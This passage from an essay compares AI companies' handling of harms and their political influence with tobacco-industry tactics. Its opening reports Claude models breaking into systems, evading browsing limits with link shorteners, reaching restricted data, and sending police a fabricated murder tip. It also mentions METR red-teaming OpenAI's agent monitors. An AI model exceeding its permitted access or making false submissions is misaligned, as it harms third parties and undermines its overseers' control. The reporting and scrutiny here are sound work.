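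The July search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found a further set that included a fourth break-in, from January. It reported this in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after widening the search to about 481 million transcripts and finding nothing else as serious. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated first pass had flagged. This may be the only practical way to read so many, but it means that a model of the kind under investigation did most of the reading.

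The third account, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), appeared on 9 October and covered milder behaviour. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so readers could not check most of the cases.

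Outsiders could check one incident involving an Anthropic model because the Philadelphia police came forward. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which the company had set to perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, reached a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police confirmed the date and said that the tip had gone to spam and no detective had received it.

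Anthropic did not know about the tip for 72 days. It found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). It told the public eleven days after finding the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable", with good reason, but most of it was a failure to notice the tip, which differs from a tobacco executive knowingly withholding a study for ten years.

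A company can avoid learning about harm from its products by not investigating. Anthropic investigated thoroughly, though often after a prompt from outside, such as OpenAI's admission in July and the files for METR in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another case, in which an outside tip in April 2026 alerted the company that a few contractors had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, including one of its most capable. Anthropic disclosed this in a risk report that also corrected the previous one. Few companies publish corrections of their own safety claims, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so.

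The White House now requires disclosure, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026), so future reports of this kind will be weaker evidence of a company's candour.

### What outside testers may publish

A company's account of itself is more credible when someone independent has seen the underlying records. METR has done this kind of work at several frontier developers. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* describes how METR attacked the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents in order to find their weak points. METR has published a similar report on Anthropic. Outsiders can run such tests only if the company gives them access, and readers have to trust METR about what its testers saw.

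METR's work at Anthropic shows how much depends on trust. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because models that help to build their successors may improve faster than people can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be a surprise.

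METR published this conclusion without a majority of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the stated reason, that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

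The oil industry's 1980 booklet left out the alarming forecast and kept the reassurance, whereas Anthropic removed the alarming estimate but kept the evidence for it. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a method that doubles the pace of research would be very valuable to a rival. But that reason serves safety and profit equally well, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a given cut.

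Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked in November for METR's full report on Anthropic. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in a written reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White called the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would meet most of the stated objection, since a committee that kept the text secret would not speed up anyone's AI development. Anthropic could still answer that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak.

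The wording of Anthropic's August risk report is harder to defend than the redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research by a large amount, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

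This has the form of downplaying because an internal assessment and a public statement from the same month covered the same subject, but the public statement left out the worrying half of the uncertainty. The public statement was true on the company's best estimate, and 1.97 is very close to two, but the factor of two was the number readers would look for. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

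Anyone hiding the private estimate would not have given it to an evaluator who was free to criticise the report. The misleading impression lasted less than three months and ended because of access Anthropic had granted. The company can also decline such access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September it chose not to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

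METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had shaped the project. For instance, it had offered participants a "silent exit option". Readers therefore can't infer anything, good or bad, from a company's absence from such a report.

### Which harms companies report freely

Frontier developers are most open about what their models do wrong in tests. These reports usually involve few victims, include a remedy, and show customers and governments that the company is watching for problems. Developers also often warn of future catastrophe. Both kinds of disclosure have drawbacks for the company, as the rebuke from the Philadelphia police shows, but neither requires it to say that people are worse off for using its products.

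Reporters and departing employees, not the companies, revealed the facts about chatbots and children, research on jobs, and unflattering results at DeepMind. The contrast with what companies disclose themselves is partly a selection effect, because reporters can only uncover what companies did not publish. A false tip is also easier to document than a user's growing loneliness, because it appears in a dated log. Even so, the subjects that companies kept internal tend to involve sales, hiring or a deliberate decision about the product. OpenAI's distress figures are the main exception, but they measure how common distress is among users, not how much ChatGPT contributes to it.

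The charge that AI developers downplay present harms therefore has some support, though the strength of the evidence varies by company. Meta comes closest to fitting the charge, because of what it allowed its chatbots to do. The allegation about OpenAI's economists would be serious if a suppressed study turned up. Anthropic has mostly been open, though one of its statements, about a risk rather than a present harm, was more reassuring than the private text behind it. None of these episodes involves a company finding harm to users in an experiment and then withholding the result, as Meta allegedly did with Project Mercury. Chatbot makers could run such an experiment by paying some users to stop using chatbots for a month, and the results would be far more informative than another incident report.

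## Paying for research and controlling the data

An experiment like that needs a sponsor, and the companies that sell chatbots are the obvious candidates because they have the money and the usage records. US cigarette makers took on a similar role in 1954, when they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill of Hill & Knowlton had convinced their chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, quote a 1986 statement in which the council said it had spent more than $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 papers. They accept that much of this research was good.

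The method predates the tobacco committee. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* traces it to a foundation that the sugar industry formed in 1943 to fund research supporting its position. The foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the committee in 1954.

### How honest studies can add up to a misleading picture

A sponsor who chooses the question can influence the evidence before any research begins. The council spent most of its money on subjects other than the health effects of smoking, such as the basic biology of cancer. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero describes how law firms acting for the companies paid for studies of how genes, stress and low-protein diets affect health. Such studies can be sound and still draw attention away from cigarettes. The industry also avoided some questions. *The Policy Dystopia Model* reports that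 the Tobacco Institute decided against studying how children saw smoking because it doubted it would get the results it wanted.

Funders also choose whom to pay. A board of respected scientists reviewed many of the council's grants, but from 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects". Ernest Pepples, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1978 memo that some of these were meant to find "scientists and medical doctors who might serve as industry witnesses". The lawyers didn't need to bribe anyone, because they could find scientists who already doubted the link with cancer and pay for their next studies.

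The Center for Indoor Air Research, which the companies founded in 1988, also had two ways of awarding money. Of the projects funded through its scientific board, 70% studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved a separate set, and almost two-thirds of those studied second-hand smoke, though most measured people's exposure and not whether it made them ill. Bero suggests that the scientific board's grants gave the center credibility, while the executives' projects may have produced data for hearings and lawsuits.

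A sponsor that chooses which results to publish can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory, INBIFO, in 1970 and hired a Swedish professor, Ragnar Rylander, to coordinate it. He reported the findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. They withheld evidence that the smoke drifting off a burning cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The laboratory did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

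The last step is to present the favourable work to officials. Proceedings from 11 symposia on passive smoking appeared between 1965 and 1993. None were peer-reviewed, and the tobacco industry or its affiliates had sponsored six of the symposia. The industry then cited symposium articles to regulators as though they had passed peer review. Six scientists funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research testified at government hearings, and all of their statements supported the industry's position that second-hand smoke is not harmful.

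Some of the research was also dishonest. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one of the center's studies, which witnesses had cited before numerous agencies as evidence that good ventilation made smoking restrictions unnecessary. But the method did not depend on fraud. Bero reports that industry-sponsored studies reach conclusions that favour the sponsor more often than other studies do, yet their methods are not consistently better or worse. Peer review therefore offers limited protection, because referees judge only the submitted paper and do not see what the sponsor chose not to commission or release.

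The 1998 settlement between US states and the cigarette makers dissolved both research bodies, and Kessler's 2006 judgment barred the companies from re-creating them, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Between the settlement and the judgment, Philip Morris started a new research programme with a similar structure. Three of the programme's six scientific advisers had earlier ties to the Center for Indoor Air Research.

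### Measuring the funding effect

The funding effect is the tendency of studies paid for by an industry to reach conclusions that suit it. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) is the classic measurement of this effect. It covered 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors who did not know who had written the reviews rated their quality and classified their conclusions. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of the 39 reviews that concluded passive smoking was not harmful.

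Barnes and Bero then tested whether other factors, such as a review's quality, topic, year or peer-review status, could explain the pattern. None of these predicted the conclusion, but an author's industry tie did, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10% of independent reviews found no harm, that ratio would mean about 91% of reviews by tied authors did, making that conclusion about nine times as likely, not 88 times. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is a very large effect.

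The study cannot show whether the money changed anyone's mind. It counted authors as tied if they had taken industry funding or joined in industry-sponsored activities, but the companies were looking for people who already agreed with them, so the authors' views may have come before the ties. The difference hardly matters to a health official reading the reviews, because the industry had added confident reassurance to the literature either way. Ten of the reassuring reviews came from authors with no known tie, so the industry did not have to create all the disagreement.

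Tobacco in Australia cites a 2017 analysis of papers in a single toxicology journal. Of the papers by authors with tobacco industry ties, 76% drew conclusions that served the industry, and none drew unfavourable ones.

### Industry money in AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla applied this argument to AI. They looked up every tenure-track research professor in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched websites and CVs for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Among the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Among the 33 with known funding who had published on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020, 19 (58%) had received such a grant or award, and 32 had some financial tie if past jobs, internships and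 graduate fellowships also count.

The 97% figure is striking, but it counts a summer internship ten years earlier as a tie and leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties are unknown. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share falls to 65%. The paper's tables also weaken the suspicion that companies singled out their potential critics. Of the 83 AI professors whose funding is known, 48 had received company money. That is also 58%, so companies seem to have paid ethics researchers about as often as others in the field.

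Abdalla and Abdalla counted the researchers who received money but did not classify their conclusions. Barnes and Bero could report a funding effect because they had classified the conclusions of 106 reviews on one question. The AI figures show how many researchers might be open to influence at four elite universities, and they stop in 2020, before ChatGPT was released or Anthropic existed. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intention to influence academia, but they think the money distorts research anyway, because people who need grants drift towards questions that the grant-maker likes.

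Google seems to accept that funding can bias research when the funder is a competitor. It has dismissed critical reports by the Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit group, on the grounds that Oracle funds it. The group reported, and Abdalla and Abdalla repeat, that Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. If so, the letter is a small-scale example of the final step in the tobacco industry's method, in which a company cites research it funded without disclosing the funding.

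There is better evidence that companies control research by their own staff. Jones and Sunderland (2025), in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*, cite Reuters reporting that Google sent papers on "sensitive topics" to its legal, policy and public relations teams. Reviewers demanded changes to at least three AI papers to avoid showing Google's technology in a bad light. A senior manager told researchers on another study to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Jones and Sunderland's article is an opinion piece, and they work for Issue One, which campaigns for technology regulation. However, Abdalla and Abdalla also cite Google documents with the same instruction about tone.

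They also describe allegations from former Meta employees about virtual reality. One said managers had told staff to avoid research that would produce evidence of harm to children, and that a manager answered the employee's unease with "swallow that ick". If that account is right, Meta avoided research for a worse reason than the Tobacco Institute had when it dropped the study of children, because Meta's staff apparently expected to find harm and not just an unhelpful answer.

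The test set out at the start requires money, some hold over the research, and a tie that readers cannot easily see. The faculty counts show the funding. The Google papers show a hold over employees, but readers can see that tie because the employer is printed under their names. Schmidt's letter, if the account is accurate, involved a concealed tie. None of these cases combines all three elements in research on whether an AI product harms people, so they support "same tactic" and little more.

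### Data, models and computing power

Researchers could study smoking without a cigarette company's permission. They could buy cigarettes, ask people how much they smoked and track who fell ill. Takeshi Hirayama's 1981 paper linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer, the study witnesses cited most often in hearings on smoking restrictions, did not depend on industry data. The companies delayed the science by hiding their own laboratories' findings, but they could not stop other researchers from making the same discoveries.

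Jones and Sunderland argue that technology companies have an advantage the tobacco industry never had, because they control the data needed to study their products' effects. For a chatbot, the most useful data are the conversations. A researcher can ask users how often they confide in the chatbot, but their memories are a poor substitute for a log of what they wrote, what the chatbot answered and whether they came back.

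Outsiders also have limited access to the models. Anyone can question a public chatbot, but the company may alter it halfway through a study, and it usually keeps earlier versions and the model's internal workings private. Abdalla and Abdalla think critical work is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. A researcher who wants to examine the product closely therefore has to stay on good terms with its maker, and even METR needed Anthropic's permission for access.

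Computing power is another obstacle. The cleanest way to test whether a particular training method makes a model more flattering or more addictive is to train two versions that differ only in that method. Few universities could afford to do this with a model the size of the leading commercial ones. Abdalla and Abdalla cite work showing that computing power and funding are concentrated at elite institutions, where they also found so much company money.

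This control has limits. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and researchers can inspect those on their own machines. Economists did not need Facebook's help to run the 2018 Facebook experiment. The same design would work for chatbots, though researchers could only learn whether users felt better or worse, not which feature was responsible.

Companies can also benefit from giving researchers access to their data. Jones and Sunderland recount that Meta gave selected academics data on elections, then presented one of the resulting studies as evidence that its algorithm does not drive political polarization. The researchers had warned against such a broad reading. The same collaboration also produced the 2020 deactivation results, which were not useful for Meta's publicity. Meta could choose its partners and promote the results it liked, but once it had agreed to publication,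 it could not suppress the others.

The tobacco company Philip Morris encouraged laws that would release the data behind independent studies so that it could reanalyse them. In 1998 Congress made the data from federally funded research available on request, but the law did not cover research that industry had paid for. Abdalla and Abdalla would instead like legislation to require technology companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems.

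### What businesses cite to US regulators

If AI companies were using research as the tobacco industry did, it might show in the evidence they send to government. US agencies invite written comments before they issue a rule, and must consider the ones they receive. When the Environmental Protection Agency assessed second-hand smoke in the early 1990s, the tobacco industry sent so many comments that Bero thinks they probably delayed the report, though some of the criticisms were valid and improved it. Legal scholars use the term "information capture" for the general danger that a regulated industry will gain control over a decision by supplying so much technical material that no one else can match it.

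In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy. They searched the federal government's official journal for AI-related terms and kept 40 dockets, the files agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. Each docket had to be strongly related to AI and to have led to some government response. The dockets received 13,698 comments, of which 2,664 remained after the team removed duplicates, mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages.

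A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. The researchers had marked up 101 comments by hand to test it. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false citations. The researchers sorted the resulting 26,540 citations into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and grouped the commenters by type of organisation. To keep long submissions from dominating, they compared comments of equal length.

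| Commenter | All citations, relative to businesses | Research articles, relative to businesses | Share of cited research that was their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 40% |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 14% |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 16% |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (no reliable difference) | 2% |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | not reported |

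Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation, and they mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law and more government documents but no more research. This is very different from flooding a regulator with studies. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They add that citing so little evidence conflicts with industry calls for "evidence-based" policy.

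About half of businesses' comments contained at least one reference to their own material, but no difference between types of commenter remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Just 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of the self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses. The paper's results contradict a statement in its discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. Businesses did stand out in how much of their own cited research had not yet passed peer review, at 64% compared with 39% for universities. That figure is based on only 117 citations.

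Tran and colleagues did not find that AI businesses cited themselves more than universities did or relied more on unreviewed papers. Preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review, made up 42% of all the research cited, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Earlier public health research gave reason to expect both patterns. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined comments on whether to restrict flavoured e-cigarettes. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources without peer review and sources with conflicts of interest. Tran and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Lauber and colleagues of food companies' submissions on public health, which found that industry referred to its own evidence more often than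 others did.

Tran's result conflicts fairly directly with Lauber's. It conflicts only partly with Hemmerich's, because her team compared opponents of a rule with its supporters, while Tran's team compared sectors without recording which side anyone took, so a business that wanted stricter rules and one that wanted none went into the same group.

More seriously, Tran's method would miss the tobacco strategy at its most effective. It counts a self-citation when a cited work comes from the commenter's own website or has an author at the commenter's organisation. If Philip Morris had cited a university professor whose work the Center for Indoor Air Research had paid for, the method would have counted that as a citation of independent research. To catch that, someone would have to trace who funded each of the thousands of research articles cited in the comments.

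The study also counts any firm as a "business", including hospital chains and banks as well as OpenAI, so its averages don't separate out frontier developers. The team left out reports attached to comments, which is where a company might put its own study. They also warn that their method detects self-citation less completely on websites than in research articles, which could make businesses look better than they are. One of the statistical models lists 26 dockets instead of 40, and the difference is unexplained. The study also did not measure influence. A company with lobbyists in Washington may cite little in its written comment because it has already made its case in person.

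### Research that embarrasses its funder

Defenders of industry funding can reply that AI companies pay for much safety research whose results make them look bad. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for misconduct by its own models and published what it found. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have let METR attack the systems that monitor their internal AI agents and report the weak points. In the toxicology journal, by contrast, no paper by a tobacco-affiliated author reached an unfavourable conclusion. An industry that regularly publishes evidence against its own products is not suppressing results the way Philip Morris did with its German laboratory, at least not in every case.

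The reply is weaker when it comes to which questions companies choose to fund. The tobacco council also funded a large amount of respectable science, and the companies used it in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had received the council's grants. An AI company could likewise publish every failure it finds when testing its models without ever funding a study of whether its chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

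OpenAI took part in a study with the MIT Media Lab, and the results were not flattering. The study is better evidence for the industry's defence than any number of papers on misbehaving models, because it examined how people use the product OpenAI sells. But it is only one study, and OpenAI agreed to it. Only the companies have records of how many similar proposals they have turned down, and why.

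## Trade associations, think tanks, model bills and campaign money

US law requires federal lobbyists and super PACs to report much of their spending, so political money is easier to trace than research money. These records also allow a stricter test of resemblance than comparing arguments. Lobbyists for cigarettes and for AI could independently call a rule burdensome, but if the same consultants, donors and organisations took part in both campaigns, the resemblance is no coincidence, though it still matters which tactics they carried over.

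### How a model bill travels

A model bill is a draft law that an organisation circulates for legislators in many states to introduce. The best-known supplier is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit whose members are legislators and private organisations. It has drafted legislation for state lawmakers since 1973, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). At ALEC's annual meeting in July 2025, both groups of members voted to adopt a bill against state taxes that disadvantage AI. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) explains that an outside campaign group had written the text. ALEC's legislators could then introduce the bill in their own states.

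A company that dislikes a state rule can therefore stay in the background by joining ALEC or funding a group that drafts bills, and the resulting law appears under a legislator's name. Cigarette makers had this option as corporate members of ALEC for many years, and they also lobbied the states directly. Rotman, Ballweg and Gray (2022), in *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts*, report that tobacco companies still use tactics at state capitols that appear in their old internal documents.

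ALEC's "right to compute" bill followed a Montana law sponsored by state senator Daniel Zolnikov, so it is not a simple example of this process. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) dates the Montana bill's introduction to 24 January 2025 and the governor's signature to 16 April. ALEC adopted its own version on 11 August. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, notes that ALEC's text closely follows the structure of Montana's. The State Policy Network, which links free-market think tanks, credits the Montana law to Tanner Avery and his colleagues at one of its members, the Frontier Institute in Montana.

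Montana's *Right to compute* law (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) allows the government to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". US courts normally uphold a business regulation if legislators had some rational reason for it. The Montana wording comes from the much stricter test that courts apply to laws restricting fundamental rights such as free speech. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, praises the idea for putting the burden of proof on the government.

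The law also places one duty on companies, which is to write a reasonable risk management policy if they use a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure. According to Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the policy is due "after deploying the system", so a company could connect an AI system to a power station before writing the policy.

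These provisions raise the amount of evidence officials need before they can act, but don't dispute that AI can cause harm. The higher requirement favours whoever holds the evidence, and chatbot makers hold the conversation logs a regulator would want to show that a restriction was "demonstrably necessary". The Montana law could therefore have the same effect as a doubt campaign without anyone casting doubt on a study. A later legislature could amend or repeal it, whereas a constitutional amendment, which New Hampshire legislators have considered, would be much harder to undo.

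After adopting the text, ALEC put it first among the proposals in its 2026 guide for state legislators, and other groups promoted it too. Americans for Prosperity, the advocacy group founded by the oil-refining billionaires Charles and David Koch, supports the bill in its *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) and refers readers to the Montana law and ALEC's model. The State Policy Network recommends the bill to Coloradans as a defence against their state's AI law. New Hampshire's HB 1124 builds on ALEC's version. A legislator who hears from all these groups may think they reached the same conclusion independently, when they are mostly recommending one text.

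It is much less clear that an AI company started the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, has a plausible claim to the idea. In R Street's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, he says that he has argued for a broad right to compute for 34 years, far longer than OpenAI has existed, and that he did not help write the original bill. Companies may have paid for some of the later promotion, but US nonprofits of this kind generally do not have to name their donors. Proving that a company commissioned the bill would take drafts, emails or grant records.

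### Who worked on the earlier campaigns

ALEC's work on AI continues its work on telecoms. One of its model texts calls broadband "inherently an interstate service", an argument against state regulation. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, an article on US tobacco law, identifies the same aim, preemption, as a key tobacco industry strategy. But any business that sells nationwide has an ordinary reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty, so the link to tobacco is fairly weak.

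The link to the oil industry is more direct, but it concerns electricity. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026), reports that a new trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, launched in November 2025 with members including Meta, Microsoft, Google, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and ExxonMobil. Many of the same companies belong to the older Data Center Coalition, as do OpenAI and Anthropic. Exxon took part in the 1980 meeting at which the American Petroleum Institute heard a forecast of catastrophic warming. Its membership of the new coalition is good evidence that energy companies want to supply AI's electricity, but no evidence that Exxon has taught Meta how to handle unwelcome research.

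The best-documented continuity is with cryptocurrency, and much of it involves Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the careers of the firm's former staff. Zac Moffatt, who co-founded Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto run Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network on the AI industry's side. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. Nathan Leamer, formerly Targeted Victory's vice president of public affairs, runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future.

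Build American AI's legal president, Jill Barclay, was also a managing director at Targeted Victory. She had been treasurer of a group that funded Digital Innovation for America, which attacked politicians it considered hostile to crypto and reportedly got money from Andreessen Horowitz. Another former Targeted Victory executive, Josh Arnold, joined Andreessen Horowitz and registered to lobby on AI. Targeted Victory thus connects the donors, the campaign committees and the lobbyists.

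Some of the methods came from crypto campaigning, along with staff. A Targeted Victory vice president ran Stand With Crypto, which scored candidates on their support for the crypto industry, and Build American AI has since sent candidates a questionnaire on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes the donors as drawing on crypto's success in the 2024 elections. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) summarises Fairshake's approach as building an enormous fund, using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome rules, and rewarding allies in both parties.

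Scoring politicians and threatening to spend against them are aggressive ways to seek lighter regulation, but they require different skills from hiding a laboratory's results. None of the work that Transformer attributes to these consultants involved disputing research on a product's harm. Their closest known work on a platform company's reputation came to light in 2022, when the Washington Post revealed that Meta had hired Targeted Victory, allegedly to turn the public against its rival TikTok. That campaign attacked a competitor's product instead of defending Meta's. The personnel records therefore strongly support the claim that AI's campaigners learned from crypto's, but the claim that they learned from tobacco's is speculative.

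### Federal lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of disclosures by the Project On Government Oversight's news division. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. Since the start of 2024 the three have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

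Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's spending shows that this is an exaggeration. The combined total covers companies that want different things, and lobbying reports list the subject of a meeting but not the position the lobbyist took. Nvidia may be spending on export controls, and Anthropic may be supporting a bill that OpenAI opposes.

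Public Citizen's count of lobbyists is larger and covers far more than the AI industry. Tanglis and O'Grady searched reports filed with the House of Representatives for references to AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found 3,570 people who had lobbied on at least one of these in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022.

A lobbyist who spends most of the year on hospital payments and mentions AI once counts as a full AI lobbyist. Some of the growth in the count must also reflect how many subjects now involve AI. The clients with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, had 91, Microsoft had 63 and Meta had 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the 31 clients on the published list, all of which had at least 28.

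Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, because several clients can hire the same lobbyist. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients for 18%. Legislators who want to hear about harm to workers or children will therefore meet many more lobbyists for companies that would have to pay for the remedy than lobbyists for unions or advocacy groups. But this corporate dominance is normal in Washington, and an industry can have more lobbyists than its critics without knowing that its product is dangerous.

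### The super PACs

A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Tech Influence Watch, a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two opposed networks.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First formed some months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Each has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Meta paid for four committees of its own, which worked mostly on state politics.

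| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main disclosed donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic staff, about $3.2 million; Public First Action, a nonprofit | Meta, $65 million, of which it got $25 million back |
| Undisclosed money | Donors to its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI | Most donors to Public First Action | None reported |
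| Spending | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races by late October | $1.9 million by June |

The figures for the two networks come from the *Leading the Future* and *Public First* pages of Citation Needed's tracker, which the writer Molly White runs. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* is the source for Meta's early spending. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, relays the New York Times's reporting on the refunds Meta received in July and August. Meta called them "adjustments" and would not explain them.

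Public fundraising claims are much higher than these totals. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million with its affiliates. Its committees have disclosed $80.8 million. The claim may include pledges and money held by Build American AI, which publishes no such accounts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reportedly cancelled a further gift of $25 million. Even an inflated total is useful, because legislators who fear a very large fund may back down before anyone spends it.

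The money is also hard to attribute to companies. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, but he and his wife gave in a personal capacity, and OpenAI maintains that it is staying out of the elections. Few politicians will find that distinction reassuring, but it means the network's conduct is not evidence of a corporate decision by OpenAI. The same caution applies to Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network.

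### What the money bought

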